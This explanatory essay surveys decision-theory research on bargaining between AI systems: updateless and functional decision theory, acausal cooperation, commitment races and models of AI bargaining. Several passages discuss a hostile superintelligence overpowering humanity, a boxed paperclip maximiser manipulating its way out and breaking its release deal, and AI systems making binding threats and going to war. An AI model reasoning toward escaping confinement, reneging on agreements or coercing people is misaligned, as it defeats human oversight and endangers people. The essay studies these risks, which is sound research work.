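Geometric UDT prevents this by giving each hypothesis a fallback equal to what that hypothesis would get from an agent that updates on what it sees. The system then chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over these fallbacks, as in Nash's solution. In the puppies and rainbows example, the fallbacks are 90 for puppies and 100 for rainbows. No policy gives more to one without giving less to the other, so the system cannot improve on the fallbacks and can keep matching the good to the world.

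In a variant of the example, each good is worth twice as much if the system makes it in the other world:

| Policy | Value by the puppy hypothesis | Value by the rainbow hypothesis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the good to the world | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Swap the goods | 180 | 200 | 190 |
| Always make puppies | 270 | 0 | 135 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 300 | 150 |

A trade between the hypotheses is now possible. If the system makes puppies where rainbows are right and rainbows where puppies are right, it doubles the value by each hypothesis's standard. Geometric UDT chooses this swap because the gains are 90 and 100, and no other policy gives gains with a larger product.

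Ordinary updateless choice would also select the swap here, since it has the highest average. The two methods give different results if goods in the other world are worth only 1.1 times as much. Always making rainbows then averages 105 and swapping averages 104.5, so an ordinary updateless system ignores the puppy hypothesis. Geometric UDT still swaps, which raises the values from 90 and 100 to 99 and 110.

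Demski notes that the chosen policy still maximises expected utility, but under a different prior from the one the designers hold. In the last example, an ordinary updateless system would swap if it gave the rainbow hypothesis a probability between 45% and 49.7% instead of 50%. Similarly, A and B could use Harsanyi's theorem by first settling on an outcome and then finding the weights that produce it.

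A commenter on Demski's post thinks that always making rainbows is correct when both hypotheses give equal weight to both worlds, because the system should then produce whatever yields more value, regardless of which world it is in. Demski agrees if the 50% figures describe what people actually want, a mixture of both goods. If people instead have one true set of values and don't know which it is, always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe for those who value puppies. They disagree about whether to maximise the best available estimate of value or to guarantee a reasonable result whichever hypothesis is true. The commenter's argument follows from expected utility, so anyone who rejects it needs a separate reason to insist on the guarantee.

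The method also fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose that we add one hypothesis that values bells and another that disvalues them equally. Any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so a policy that leaves neither worse off gives both a gain of exactly zero. Swapping puppies and rainbows in the earlier variant would still benefit the first two hypotheses, but the product of all four gains would be 90 × 100 × 0 × 0 = 0. Keeping the fallback also gives a product of zero, so the rule has no reason to prefer the swap. (Another commenter notes that the rule must exclude policies that make hypotheses worse off, because two losses multiplied together give a positive number.)

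If the agent considers so many hypotheses that every one has an exact opposite, no policy can do better under one without doing worse under another. Demski expects this to be common in systems built with machine learning. He tentatively suggests seeking improvements only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes actual human values. The designers of a single agent can exclude a hypothesis because it has no resources and can't act, but a third system in the yard that A and B excluded would still have its own steel and its own reasons to fight for more.

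## Does the agreement extend to a rival that reasons in the same way?

If A and B reasoned the same way, they might be able to cooperate without building a successor, because each could predict the other's choice by making its own.

### Cooperation between copies

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider a single Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The programs can't communicate, but each knows that the other is identical.

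A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability *p* to the other program's cooperation. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so both programs defect and get 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein object that a single algorithm produces both actions, so the programs will either both get 2 or both get 1. On this reasoning they cooperate, even though neither cares what the other gets.

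An evidential reasoner can also cooperate with an imperfect copy. Let *q* be the probability that the other cooperates if the agent does, and *r* the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 2*r* + 1, so the agent cooperates if *q* − *r* is more than one half. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that matches the agent's action 80% of the time. Here *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.2, so cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. If the opponent matched the agent only 75% of the time, both actions would be worth 1.5.

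A rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it cooperates whatever the agent does, so *q* and *r* are both 1. Cooperating with the rock is worth 2 to the agent and defecting is worth 3, so the agent defects. The agent has a reason to cooperate only if the other side's choice depends on the agent's, however likely the other side is to cooperate.

The two programs are exact copies, and they conflict only because each wants utility for itself. Two copies of the paperclip system would have nothing to fight over, because both would want paperclips no matter which copy made them. The staple system has a different goal, so it can't be an exact copy of the paperclip system. At most, the two could share a decision procedure that takes a utility function as an input.

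Some differences between programs don't prevent one agent from inferring another's choice. In an example from the discussion of *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one twin is in a red room and the other is in a blue room. Their programs are written in two languages that differ only in that the meanings of upper-case and lower-case letters are swapped. The twins' code and inputs differ, but each can swap the labels in its own reasoning to get the other's, and so infer what the other will choose.

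Relabelling won't help if two programs are only similar. Soares and Fallenstein leave open how changing one algorithm's output would affect a second algorithm that has only a rough model of the first, or that correlates with the first without referring to it. A and B would probably be similar in this looser way.

### Cooperation between agents that never meet

Treutlein models agents that reason alike but have different goals and live too far apart in a vast universe to affect each other. In *evidential cooperation*, each agent uses some of its resources to further the others' goals, because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same for it.

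In one example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and each cares about what happens in both places. Alice's utility is the total number of units spent on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so *x* units spent on it in one place give him √(2*x*). If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or 3.16. Under Nash's solution, with this outcome as the disagreement point, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.30 and Bob 3.85.

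Alice and Bob spend the same amount on Bob's goal even though she is twice as rich. If she spent 3 units on it and he spent 0.7, Alice would still get 11.30, but Bob would get only 3.63, because Alice's third unit would do less for him than a second unit of his own. Whenever two agents trade off the same two goals at different rates, they could both do better by shifting resources in opposite directions.

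Treutlein proves more generally that when utilities add up across places and each agent's frontier is smooth, the outcome is Pareto optimal only if every agent maximises the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. For Alice and Bob, that sum is Alice's utility plus 1.92 times Bob's. In Harsanyi's theorem, a single successor maximises this kind of sum, but here each agent has to maximise it separately.

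The agents must also arrive at the same weights without talking to each other. One proposal is to rescale all the utility functions to have the same variance, then add them up. But this can leave an agent worse off than if it had never taken part. In an example from Treutlein, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility so that player 2 gains 3. Player 2 has nothing to offer in return, because its best action for itself is already its best action for player 1. Maximizing the rescaled sum requires player 1 to make the sacrifice. Nash's rule avoids this because it never leaves anyone below the disagreement point, and its outcome again determines the weights.

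Treutlein uses the *dependency equilibrium*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, to show that cooperation can be stable. In this equilibrium, the agents share beliefs about what everyone will do, and each agent's action has the highest expected utility given what that action indicates about what the others will do. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one example, and Nash's solution is another.

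However, the concept of dependency equilibrium rules out very little. Every outcome that is at least as good for everyone as pure self-interest qualifies. In the proof, each agent believes that if it departed from the plan, the others would turn out to be acting only in their own interest. Given these beliefs, a plan that gives Alice nearly all the gains is as stable as one that shares them. Nobody departs from the plan, so nobody finds out whether the beliefs are true. Cooperation on particular terms therefore still depends on the agents independently picking Nash's solution because it stands out.

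The number of agents matters too. Suppose that each agent can produce either 2 units of utility for each of two goals or 3 units for its own goal alone. It thinks that any other agent is equally likely to have either goal, and that everyone will choose as it does. With one other agent, it expects 4 units for its own goal from cooperating and 4.5 from defecting. With ten others, it expects 22 from cooperating and 18 from defecting. An agent that cooperates produces 1 unit less for its own goal but gains an average of half a unit from each of the others, so cooperating is better only if there are at least three others.

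Even among very many agents, the gains depend on how likely each thinks it is that the others have a different goal. Treutlein considers two goals and gives every agent the same resources. Let *p* be the probability that an agent assigns to another agent sharing its goal. If utility is the square root of the resources spent on a goal, Nash's solution raises each agent's expected utility by

√(1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*))/*p* − 1.

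When *p* is 50%, each agent spends half its resources on the other goal and gains 41%. When *p* is 75%, each spends 10% and gains 5%. Treutlein, following the researcher Stuart Armstrong, calls this steep fall a "double decrease" because it has two causes. An agent that thinks few others have the other goal expects help from fewer of them, and each of those gives less because it thinks few others have the first agent's goal.

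The fall is slower if utility is logarithmic, as the table shows. (The percentages for logarithmic utility count one unit of resources as zero utility.)

| Probability that another agent shares one's goal | Gain with square-root utility | Gain with logarithmic utility, 100 units each | Gain with logarithmic utility, a billion units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 17% | 30% |
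| 90% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

If an agent suspects that agents with the other goal are less likely to reason as it does, it should give them less weight, just as if there were fewer of them.

These results do not apply directly to the steel yard, because A and B, unlike Treutlein's agents, can seize each other's resources. If A misjudges how similar B is and cooperates when B does not, A may lose its own steel as well as B's help.

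### When the two sides are not mirror images

Even with a perfect predictor of B's behaviour, A would not know what to do if B's behaviour depended on A's in a complicated way. Yudkowsky describes this difficulty for the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Timeless Decision Theory*. An agent that simply expects the other to cooperate should defect, as it would against the rock. It wants to cooperate only when the other agent will cooperate if and only if it does. But the other agent has the same requirement, so each agent's decision depends on how the other's decision depends on its own, and so on without end.

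In a symmetrical game, an agent can stop this regress by expecting the other to reach the same conclusion. But suppose A will demand nine-tenths of the steel if B would give way, and half if B would stand firm. B will stand firm if doing so would make A ask for half, and give way if A would demand nine-tenths regardless. Each agent needs to know the other's rule before it can choose its own, and because the rules differ, neither can infer the other's from its own.

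Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that he had no general way to resolve this. Treutlein runs into the same problem with evidential cooperation. An agent would like to work out what each of its possible choices indicates about the other agent, then pick the best choice. But the other agent is trying to do the same, so each has to make some of its choices while it is still forming its beliefs. An agent may also change what the other believes by committing to a particular response. A commenter on *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* says that cases with several agents are still an open problem in general. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes avoid this regress by proving facts about each other.

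*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that functional decision theory (FDT), the later theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, can fail even between copies if they have different roles. FDT treats an agent's choice as the output of a mathematical function. In the paper's example, someone clones an agent, then randomly makes one clone a prison guard and the other an inmate. Each clone learns its own role and chooses without communicating. The table gives the inmate's payoff first.

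| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard considers what would happen if the function returned a different action for the observation "I am the guard". Changing that output doesn't change what the function returns for "I am the inmate", so the guard treats the inmate's choice as fixed. Defecting then gains the guard 2 if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect and get −1 and 0 instead of 3 and 4. An agent following this theory that knew it was about to be cloned would therefore want to abandon the theory and commit to cooperating in either role. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same fault in causal decision theory.

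A commenter replied by quoting a footnote from the paper that introduced the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the function returns a whole policy instead of a single action. In that version, an agent with an even chance of each role expects 3.5 from cooperating in both, −0.5 from defecting in both, and 0.5 from cooperating in only one, so it cooperates in both. The original poster accepted the correction, so the objection holds only against the simpler version. UDT 1.1 fixed UDT 1.0 in the same way.

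The game is also less asymmetrical than it looks. The guard always gets 1 more than an inmate would in the same position. The zero of a utility function is arbitrary, so this difference doesn't matter, and the clones could swap labels just as the twins in the coloured rooms do. Choosing whole policies is more useful when relabelling can't remove the difference between the roles.

Like UDT 1.1, this repair needs a single agent to choose for both sides, so it doesn't help A and B. A would have reason to give weight to B's utility only if A's prior went back far enough to include the possibility that A would have B's values, or that B would be the one with the power to help or harm A.

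### Does a winner owe anything to a powerless rival?

Suppose that A has already won all the steel, and B can neither help nor harm it. Some people hope that a superintelligent AI that had overpowered humanity would still leave humans a few stars, because a system that intelligent would follow a decision theory that recommends cooperation.

Soares argues that this misunderstands the theory. A paperclip maximiser cooperates with its copy because that leads to more paperclips, and it won't give up stars unless it expects to gain by it. In Treutlein's example, player 1 has the same reason not to make a sacrifice for a player with nothing to offer.

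Soares considers someone who has a paperclip maximiser locked in a box and offers to release it in return for half the universe. After studying it, this person estimates a 50% chance that it would keep the deal, decides that an expected quarter of the universe is good enough, and opens the box. But this person would also have released any treacherous system that looked the same. The maximiser's intention to keep the deal therefore did nothing to get it out, and breaking the deal lets it make twice as many paperclips.

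To get a real bargain, the person would have to understand the system well enough to release it if and only if it would keep its side. Soares thinks that anyone who could do this could probably build a system with good values instead, and wouldn't need the bargain. He also expects the maximiser to manipulate its way out of the box long before this mattered.

His argument is convincing for bargains within a single world. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a bargain between worlds instead. If humanity succeeds in building a superintelligent system that shares its values, it could later simulate many societies that are about to build superintelligent systems. Whenever a hostile system took over a simulated society, the simulators would give it ten real planets if it bound itself to leave the people on Earth in peace, and at most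 a server to run on if it did not.

A system that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible should therefore spare Earth if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is more than one in eleven. It doesn't have to be updateless to accept this bet, since it might collect the reward itself. But it has to commit to sparing Earth before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and the simulators would withhold the reward if it tried to check first.

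The arrangement is a form of mutual insurance. Humanity gives up planets in the worlds where it succeeds to save Earth in the worlds where it fails, and the paperclip maximiser gives up Earth in the worlds where it wins to gain planets in the worlds where it loses. Matolcsi admits this is a bad deal for people who value every planet equally, because humanity gives up more planets than it saves. It makes sense for people who care much more about keeping Earth than about a few extra planets. He also agrees with Soares that humanity can't get half the universe by offering less than half in return.

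Soares had already raised three objections to this kind of bargain, and Matolcsi answers each of them:

- The outcome may already be close to certain. If humanity would need the equivalent of 75 lucky coin tosses to succeed, the successful worlds have less than one part in 10²² of the total probability, and their people could hardly afford to buy back a single star. Matolcsi doesn't believe that the odds are so bad. He adds that the calculation could start from humanity's chances 200 years ago instead of today.
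- The surviving humans wouldn't know whether to pay in paperclips or in giant gold obelisks, because they wouldn't know what the system in another world valued. Matolcsi replies that the simulators would see which system had emerged and could give it planets to use as it liked.
- The survivors might prefer to spend their resources on something else. Matolcsi answers that a small group could pay from its own share, and says that he intends to do so himself.

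The last two replies seem adequate if the simulations are as convincing as Matolcsi expects. The first is weaker because it makes the bargain depend on how far back the system's prior goes. A system that starts from today's odds may give the successful worlds almost no weight, and neither Soares nor Matolcsi has a rule for deciding which starting point is correct.

Armstrong, in *Acausal trade*, shows that what agents agree to depends on whether they negotiate before or after they know they exist. (Acausal trade is trade between agents that can't affect each other.) He imagines that every possible agent has a representative and the representatives negotiate before the universe begins. None of them knows whether its agent will exist, so they have good reason to insure one another, and the double decrease doesn't occur. Agents that already exist are less generous. If A and B could never both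 exist, an existing A has no reason to give B's goal any weight, because there is no B to do anything for it in return.

In the steel yard, a victorious A might still make concessions to B if it suspected it was in a simulation, or if it believed that B had won in another part of the universe and was treating A's goal well there. If A ruled out both, it would make concessions only if it was updateless, its prior gave B a real chance of winning, and it believed that a victorious B would have done the same for A. A can't check that last belief by asking the defeated B, because B would say yes either way.

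## What happens when both sides fix their policies in advance?

While both systems still hold steel, each has a reason to fix its policy before the other does. The game of Chicken is a simple model of this. Two drivers must each hold course or swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0. If both hold course, they crash and each gets −10. In the steel yard, holding course could mean demanding nine-tenths of the steel, and swerving could mean accepting whatever share avoids a fight.

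Suppose A is updateless and B merely reacts, meaning B learns A's policy and then does whatever is best for itself. If A's policy is to swerve, B holds course and A gets −1. If A's policy is to hold course, B swerves, because −1 is better than −10, and A gets 1. So A holds course. A's policy determines B's move, so this is an agreement with the environment like the hitchhiker's agreement with the driver, except that B would have been better off without it.

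Now suppose both are updateless, and each thinks there is a 95% chance that the other will react and a 5% chance that it will hold course whatever happens. Under this prior, holding course is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45. Reacting is worth −0.05, if we assume two reactive drivers would toss a coin to decide who swerves. Both drivers therefore hold course and crash. Each calculated correctly from its prior but met the kind of opponent it had thought unlikely.

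The table gives the payoffs of three policies to the driver that adopts them.

| Driver's policy | Other always holds course | Other always swerves | Other reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold course | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| Always swerve | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| React | −1 | 1 | 0 on average, with a coin toss |

Exact copies would both swerve, by the same reasoning that lets them cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but A and B aren't copies.

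### Demski's argument against updateless bargaining

Abram Demski argued in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that this is a flaw in the idea of updatelessness itself. He starts from the claim that an updateless agent wants to decide first in every game, or at least to have the option, because deciding early can't hurt an agent that is free to decide to wait. Agent A decides "first" in this sense if agent B takes A's policy as given when reasoning, even if B moves earlier in time.

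One commenter doubted that an opponent could exploit an agent for thinking longer, and proposed a program to make the point. For each action, the program looks for the highest payoff it can prove the action guarantees, and it takes the action with the best guarantee. Another commenter asked what a human should do in a game of Chicken against this program if it had enough computing power to simulate the human. The human should hold course, because the program will predict this, prove that swerving guarantees −1 and holding course only −10, and swerve. The first commenter accepted the result. The program loses to a much weaker player because it uses its extra computing power to learn what that player will do.

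The same commenter had suggested that the program could deter such opponents by crashing into anyone who had become reckless in order to exploit it. It would have to prove that its opponent will hold course, and then not treat this as a settled fact. This is called *logical updatelessness*, and nobody knows how to build it in general. The replies therefore do little to weaken Demski's first premise.

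Demski next claims that an agent that decides first decides with less knowledge. When two updateless agents meet, he writes, "It's a race to make the most uninformed decision." An agent can learn what its rival will do by looking or, as the program did, by thinking, so an updateless agent that wants to avoid learning this must choose its policy after very little thought. Choosing a policy is also harder than choosing an action, since a policy has to cover every situation. Demski adds that the best available theory of reasoning under mathematical uncertainty guarantees almost nothing about the quality of an agent's early beliefs.

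The third premise is that agents need to learn to reach the same equilibrium. In Chicken, it is an equilibrium for A to hold course and B to swerve, and so is the reverse. Most accounts of how players settle on one of these rely on repeated play, real or imagined. An agent that refuses to learn can't use this method, which isn't very good anyway because repetition changes the game. By a result called the folk theorem, patient players of a repeated game can end up in a huge range of equilibria, some of them terrible for everyone.

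Demski says he is conveying intuitions here and has no proof. Agents might coordinate without learning if one outcome stood out to both, as Treutlein hopes Nash's solution will. In this game, however, the outcome that stands out is for both drivers to swerve, which isn't an equilibrium because each driver does better to hold course if the other swerves.

cousin_it replied that Demski was asking for too much, because no player of a game with several agents can be the best against all others. The table bears this out: holding course is the best policy against a driver that reacts and the worst against one that never swerves. The claim also holds for more sophisticated policies. Whatever policy an agent adopts, someone could write an opponent that crashes into that policy and swerves for every other. Another commenter concluded that game theory sets a limit on what any decision theory can achieve,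 since it applies however the players reason, and even if they don't reason at all. The commenter's example was a species of lizard in which three kinds of male follow different mating strategies.

Demski accepted most of this but thought it missed his complaint. No policy is best in every single-agent problem either, because an agent may be wrong about its environment. But a single agent can work out the best policy given its uncertainty, and that is usually a satisfying answer. He wanted an equally satisfying answer for games, one that applies the same reasoning to other agents as to everything else in the world. The 0.45 in the example is an answer of this kind, but its quality depends on how accurate the 95% is.

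His last premise is that separate agents have no common prior that could supply such numbers. The branches of one updateless agent can coordinate because they all start from the same beliefs. Some moral theories propose a similar method for separate people, who would choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they will be. Demski objects that the parties can't tell whether they are behind the same veil without looking out from behind their own. In practice, people's beliefs are similar enough for many purposes because they have all spent a long time learning about the same world. An agent that sets aside what it has learned therefore loses the main reason to expect others to share its beliefs.

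None of the replies answers this premise, which is the most damaging one. If A and B had a common prior and knew it, they could both work out which of them should swerve, even if that meant agreeing to toss a coin. Demski suggested that agents might learn to be updateless, so that each constructs its veil carefully enough to match the others'. He wasn't sure this would help, but he still thought agents should be updateless about ordinary facts, such as how a coin has landed.

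### Commitment races

Also in 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo named the general problem the *commitment race*. It arises between agents that care only about the future consequences of their actions, and not about how they came to face their options. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to any credible threat unless they need to protect a reputation. Whichever commits first can therefore control what the other does. Each has a reason to commit before it learns what the other has committed to or has thought about whether the commitment is wise.

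In his main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than Nash's solution would give as bullying, and the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. They meet years later and go to war. In the matter-sharing example, the two solutions differed by only 5% of the stock, but an agent that has bound itself to punish any excess must punish even that.

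Kokotajlo argues that even a very intelligent system might make a commitment whose dangers are obvious to us, because the pressure to commit applies from the start, when the system may be less wise than it will later become. He also expects threats to be a bigger problem between AI systems than between people. People can rarely make themselves unable to back down, but a system might do it by editing its code, and might be able to prove to others that it has.

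One objection is that a commitment achieves nothing unless the other side learns of it. A driver who throws out the steering wheel gains no advantage over a driver wearing a blindfold, and if both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is also a commitment, because the driver must then act on prior beliefs alone. The blindfold protects its wearer from pressure, but it doesn't prevent a crash if the other driver has already thrown out the wheel or has guessed that the wearer will swerve.

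Other commenters proposed that agents make conditional commitments, such as a promise to punish bullies, with listed exceptions. This would help an agent that had merely failed to think of some reasonable rule for sharing. But the agent making the commitment needs time to work out the right exceptions, and while doing so it may discover that some rivals will threaten it no matter what. Making an exception for those rivals would mean giving in to them.

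An updateless agent might not have to hurry to commit. It could wait until a threat arrives and then do whatever it would have committed to if it had considered the threat earlier with its present intelligence. Kokotajlo responds that nobody knows how much of the agent's present knowledge this imagined earlier self should have. If the earlier self knows that the rival never swerves, it will decide to swerve. If it knows very little, it may choose a policy that the agent now has good reason to think disastrous.

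Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. A sane agent would refuse unfair demands just often enough that making them brings no benefit, and it would treat early and late demands the same way. Its rivals would then gain nothing by racing to commit first. He had designed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents would be doomed to betray each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he recommended similar doubt about whether such agents would be doomed to commitment races.

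This would work if every rival chose its demand in light of such a policy, but a rival may have fixed its demand before it knew it would meet a sane agent. A comment on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 research plan by the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes this point about agents that never give in to threats. Threatening an agent known to have this policy is irrational, but the threatener may have expected a different policy when it committed. A rival could also try to use Yudkowsky's method against other agents by punishing any whose idea of fairness is too far from its own.

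Parfit described the danger in 1984 with a story about two people on a desert island. One has a bomb, always carries out threats, and uses them to force the other to work. The victim becomes a person who ignores all threats, and makes this obvious, so threatening them is no longer worthwhile. Then the owner of the bomb forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The victim refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thought it had been rational to become such a person but irrational to refuse, a position close to Schwarz's view of blackmail.

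Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, said he couldn't turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it equally plausible that clever agents would try to win commitment races, or mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He had described what a solution should look like but not how to derive one. His reply therefore suggests that agents that already share his view of fairness could avoid commitment races, but it gives no reason to think that all capable agents will share that view.

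Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic. He expects most AI systems to handle these situations at least as well as people do, partly because real agents seldom care only about future consequences. People learn norms about promises and fairness from their history, and they often resist bullies even when doing so hurts them, which makes bullying a poor strategy among them. Dai was less reassured, because systems that learn from people may end up only as competent as people, who often give in to threats.

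### Should an agent learn what its rival will do?

Martín Soto argues that updatelessness replaces one risk with another. An agent that responds to what its rival does can always choose the best response, so it never crashes, but this lets the rival steer it. An updateless agent avoids being steered by refusing to let its action depend on the rival, but it may crash because its prior was wrong.

An agent faces this choice with every piece of information, including mathematical facts. Soto imagines a counterfactual mugging in which the coin is the trillionth digit of pi. An agent that doesn't know whether the digit is odd or even does best with a policy of paying, as it would with an ordinary coin. If it works out the digit first and acts only on what it knows, it will refuse to pay and lose the benefit of the bet. But an agent that avoided mathematics for this reason would do badly at almost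 everything else.

Soto argues that a rival could still influence an agent that learned everything and then decided which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned. If the decision didn't depend on any of it, the agent would be ignoring the information, as before.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because it can respond to any fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that this only moves the problem to the earlier self, which has to choose which facts may affect which actions before it knows those facts. If A's earlier self decides to take account of B's threats and B's earlier self decides to ignore A's, A will give way. If both decide to ignore each other's threats, they will fight.

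A commenter on Soto's argument proposed that agents should learn freely from their own calculations and be updateless only about what they observe. No agent would then have a reason to stop thinking. The rule is sensible if everyone follows it, but an agent that follows it alone is in the same position as the program that had to swerve because it had enough computing power to simulate a human driver.

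It isn't clear whether updateless or reactive agents would do better in the long run. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who stake everything on a favourable bet and usually go bankrupt before cautious ones do, but reactive agents may lose most of their resources to bullies. In the game of Chicken above, holding course does better than reacting if more than 90% of other drivers react, and worse if fewer do. If drivers kept switching to whichever policy was doing better, one in ten would end up always holding course. Then 1% of all meetings would end in a crash, and drivers of both kinds would average −0.1, compared with 0 if everyone reacted.

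Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent systems will converge on one form of updatelessness and coordinate easily without commitment races. Greater intelligence may not make coordination much easier. A more intelligent system is better at beating a human at Go but no better at beating a copy of itself, and Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy.

### Collective action and bargaining

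In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni distinguishes problems posed by nature from problems posed by other agents, a distinction that also separates two kinds of cooperation problem. In a *collective action problem*, which he describes as posed by nature, the agents agree on an outcome they would all prefer and only need a way to reach it. In a *bargaining problem*, they prefer different outcomes on the Pareto frontier, and the obstacle is the other agents.

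The Prisoner's Dilemma is a collective action problem. Suppose each player can verifiably commit to cooperate if and only if the other does. Both will gladly make this commitment, so better technology for making commitments solves the problem.

The same technology doesn't solve Chicken. Two drivers can avoid a crash if A swerves, if B swerves, or if both do, and each of these outcomes is on the Pareto frontier. If each driver commits to hold course unless the other is bound to hold course, their commitments don't determine who swerves. A driver may also use better technology to commit more quickly or more convincingly to holding course. Someone who expects advanced AI systems to avoid war because they will be good at cooperating may be thinking only of the first kind of problem.

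DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness could prevent the most careless commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, a system that had never heard of Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule could consider what it would have decided had it known the rule, and make peace. But if each system has deliberately avoided learning the other's demand to protect its own bargaining power, they are again choosing simultaneously in Chicken, and they may well have different priors.

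### A model of bargaining between AI systems

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how commitments like these might fit together. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource. Each will eventually choose a *program*, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the demands conflict. A program can depend on the other side's program. For example, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if Bob refuses. With this program, Alice gets the whole resource if Bob always gives in, but the two fight if he insists on 70%.

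In the model, T is the moment when each side first knows which single program the other has committed to. Its timing depends on when they choose their programs and check each other's, not on an imposed deadline. After T, the programs make their demands. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource accordingly. If not, each does whatever its program specifies for that case, which might be to leave the resource alone or to attack.

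The interesting choices come before T, and there are three kinds:

- Alice can commit to a program, or make a *partial commitment* that only narrows down her later choice. She might hand over the negotiation to a successor that she has trained to follow a certain decision theory, or write a rule of impartiality into a document that Bob can inspect.
- She can open or close a channel through which she would learn about Bob's commitments, such as a server that both sides trust.
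- She can prepare, for instance by thinking for longer or by developing better ways to make commitments.

An agent can make a partial commitment instead of committing fully before it understands the situation or waiting while its rival commits. Alice could, for example, rule out accepting less than 40% and leave the rest open until she understands more. Their commitments could still be incompatible, since Bob may already have made a partial commitment to demand at least 65%.

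Closing a channel works like the blindfold. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is bound to it. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a large demand, hoping she will learn of it and give way. If she closes the channel and he knows it, he can't influence her and has less reason to make the demand. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky because Bob may close his channel too.

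The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, so it excludes both mechanisms Fearon used to explain war. Only two agents interact at a time, which removes most effects of reputation. The model also omits the choices of human developers, who might train their systems to be cooperative. These omissions make it a poor guide to how often AI systems would fight. They also make it a demanding test, because they remove the usual explanations for conflict and leave only incompatible demands.

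A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* questioned whether incompatible demands have to lead to a fight. Suppose each side wants 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, which is 49 minus half of the 4-point shortfall, so together they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it. But this requires both sides to have chosen mild penalties in advance, and an agent may expect to get more by threatening something worse.

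### Why the two sides may not reach an equilibrium

Economists usually assume that rational players will end up in a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is the best response to what the others actually do. In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni explains why he doesn't assume this about AI systems by looking at how Bob might try to avoid a clash.

Bob could read Alice's program on the server before he chooses his own, but Alice may have foreseen this. If Bob looks first, he will probably adapt to whatever he finds, so Alice can write her program to demand more if he looks. Suppose it demands 80% if he looks and 50% if he doesn't, and that a clash would leave both with nothing. If Bob looks, he gets 20%. If he commits to demanding half without looking, and thinks there is a 90% chance that Alice will demand no more than half, he expects 45%. He does better not to look,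 despite the 10% chance of a clash.

Alternatively, Bob could choose without looking but write a program that lowers its demand if the two demands conflict. Alice's program can check for this and demand more from any program that does it. Programs that renegotiate only under certain conditions, which Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, can avoid this problem. Finally, Bob could hope that he and Alice reason similarly enough to choose compatible demands, though two agents can follow the same decision theory and still model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence.

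DiGiovanni claims that an agent can have a reason not to find out what its rival will do. The usual arguments for Nash equilibrium depend on players forming accurate beliefs about each other, and leave out the possibility that a player might get a worse deal by doing so. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that conflict is inevitable, or even that it is rational to risk it.

However, economists have proved that players who learn from repeated experience can converge on an equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that Alice's evidence about Bob may come from encounters with much lower stakes, and that Bob will have changed his own beliefs about others since then. It is unclear how she should extrapolate to a single negotiation over a large share of the world's resources. This reply seems right for a first negotiation between new systems, but less convincing for systems that make thousands of similar deals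 a day, because each could learn the other's habits before anything important was at stake.

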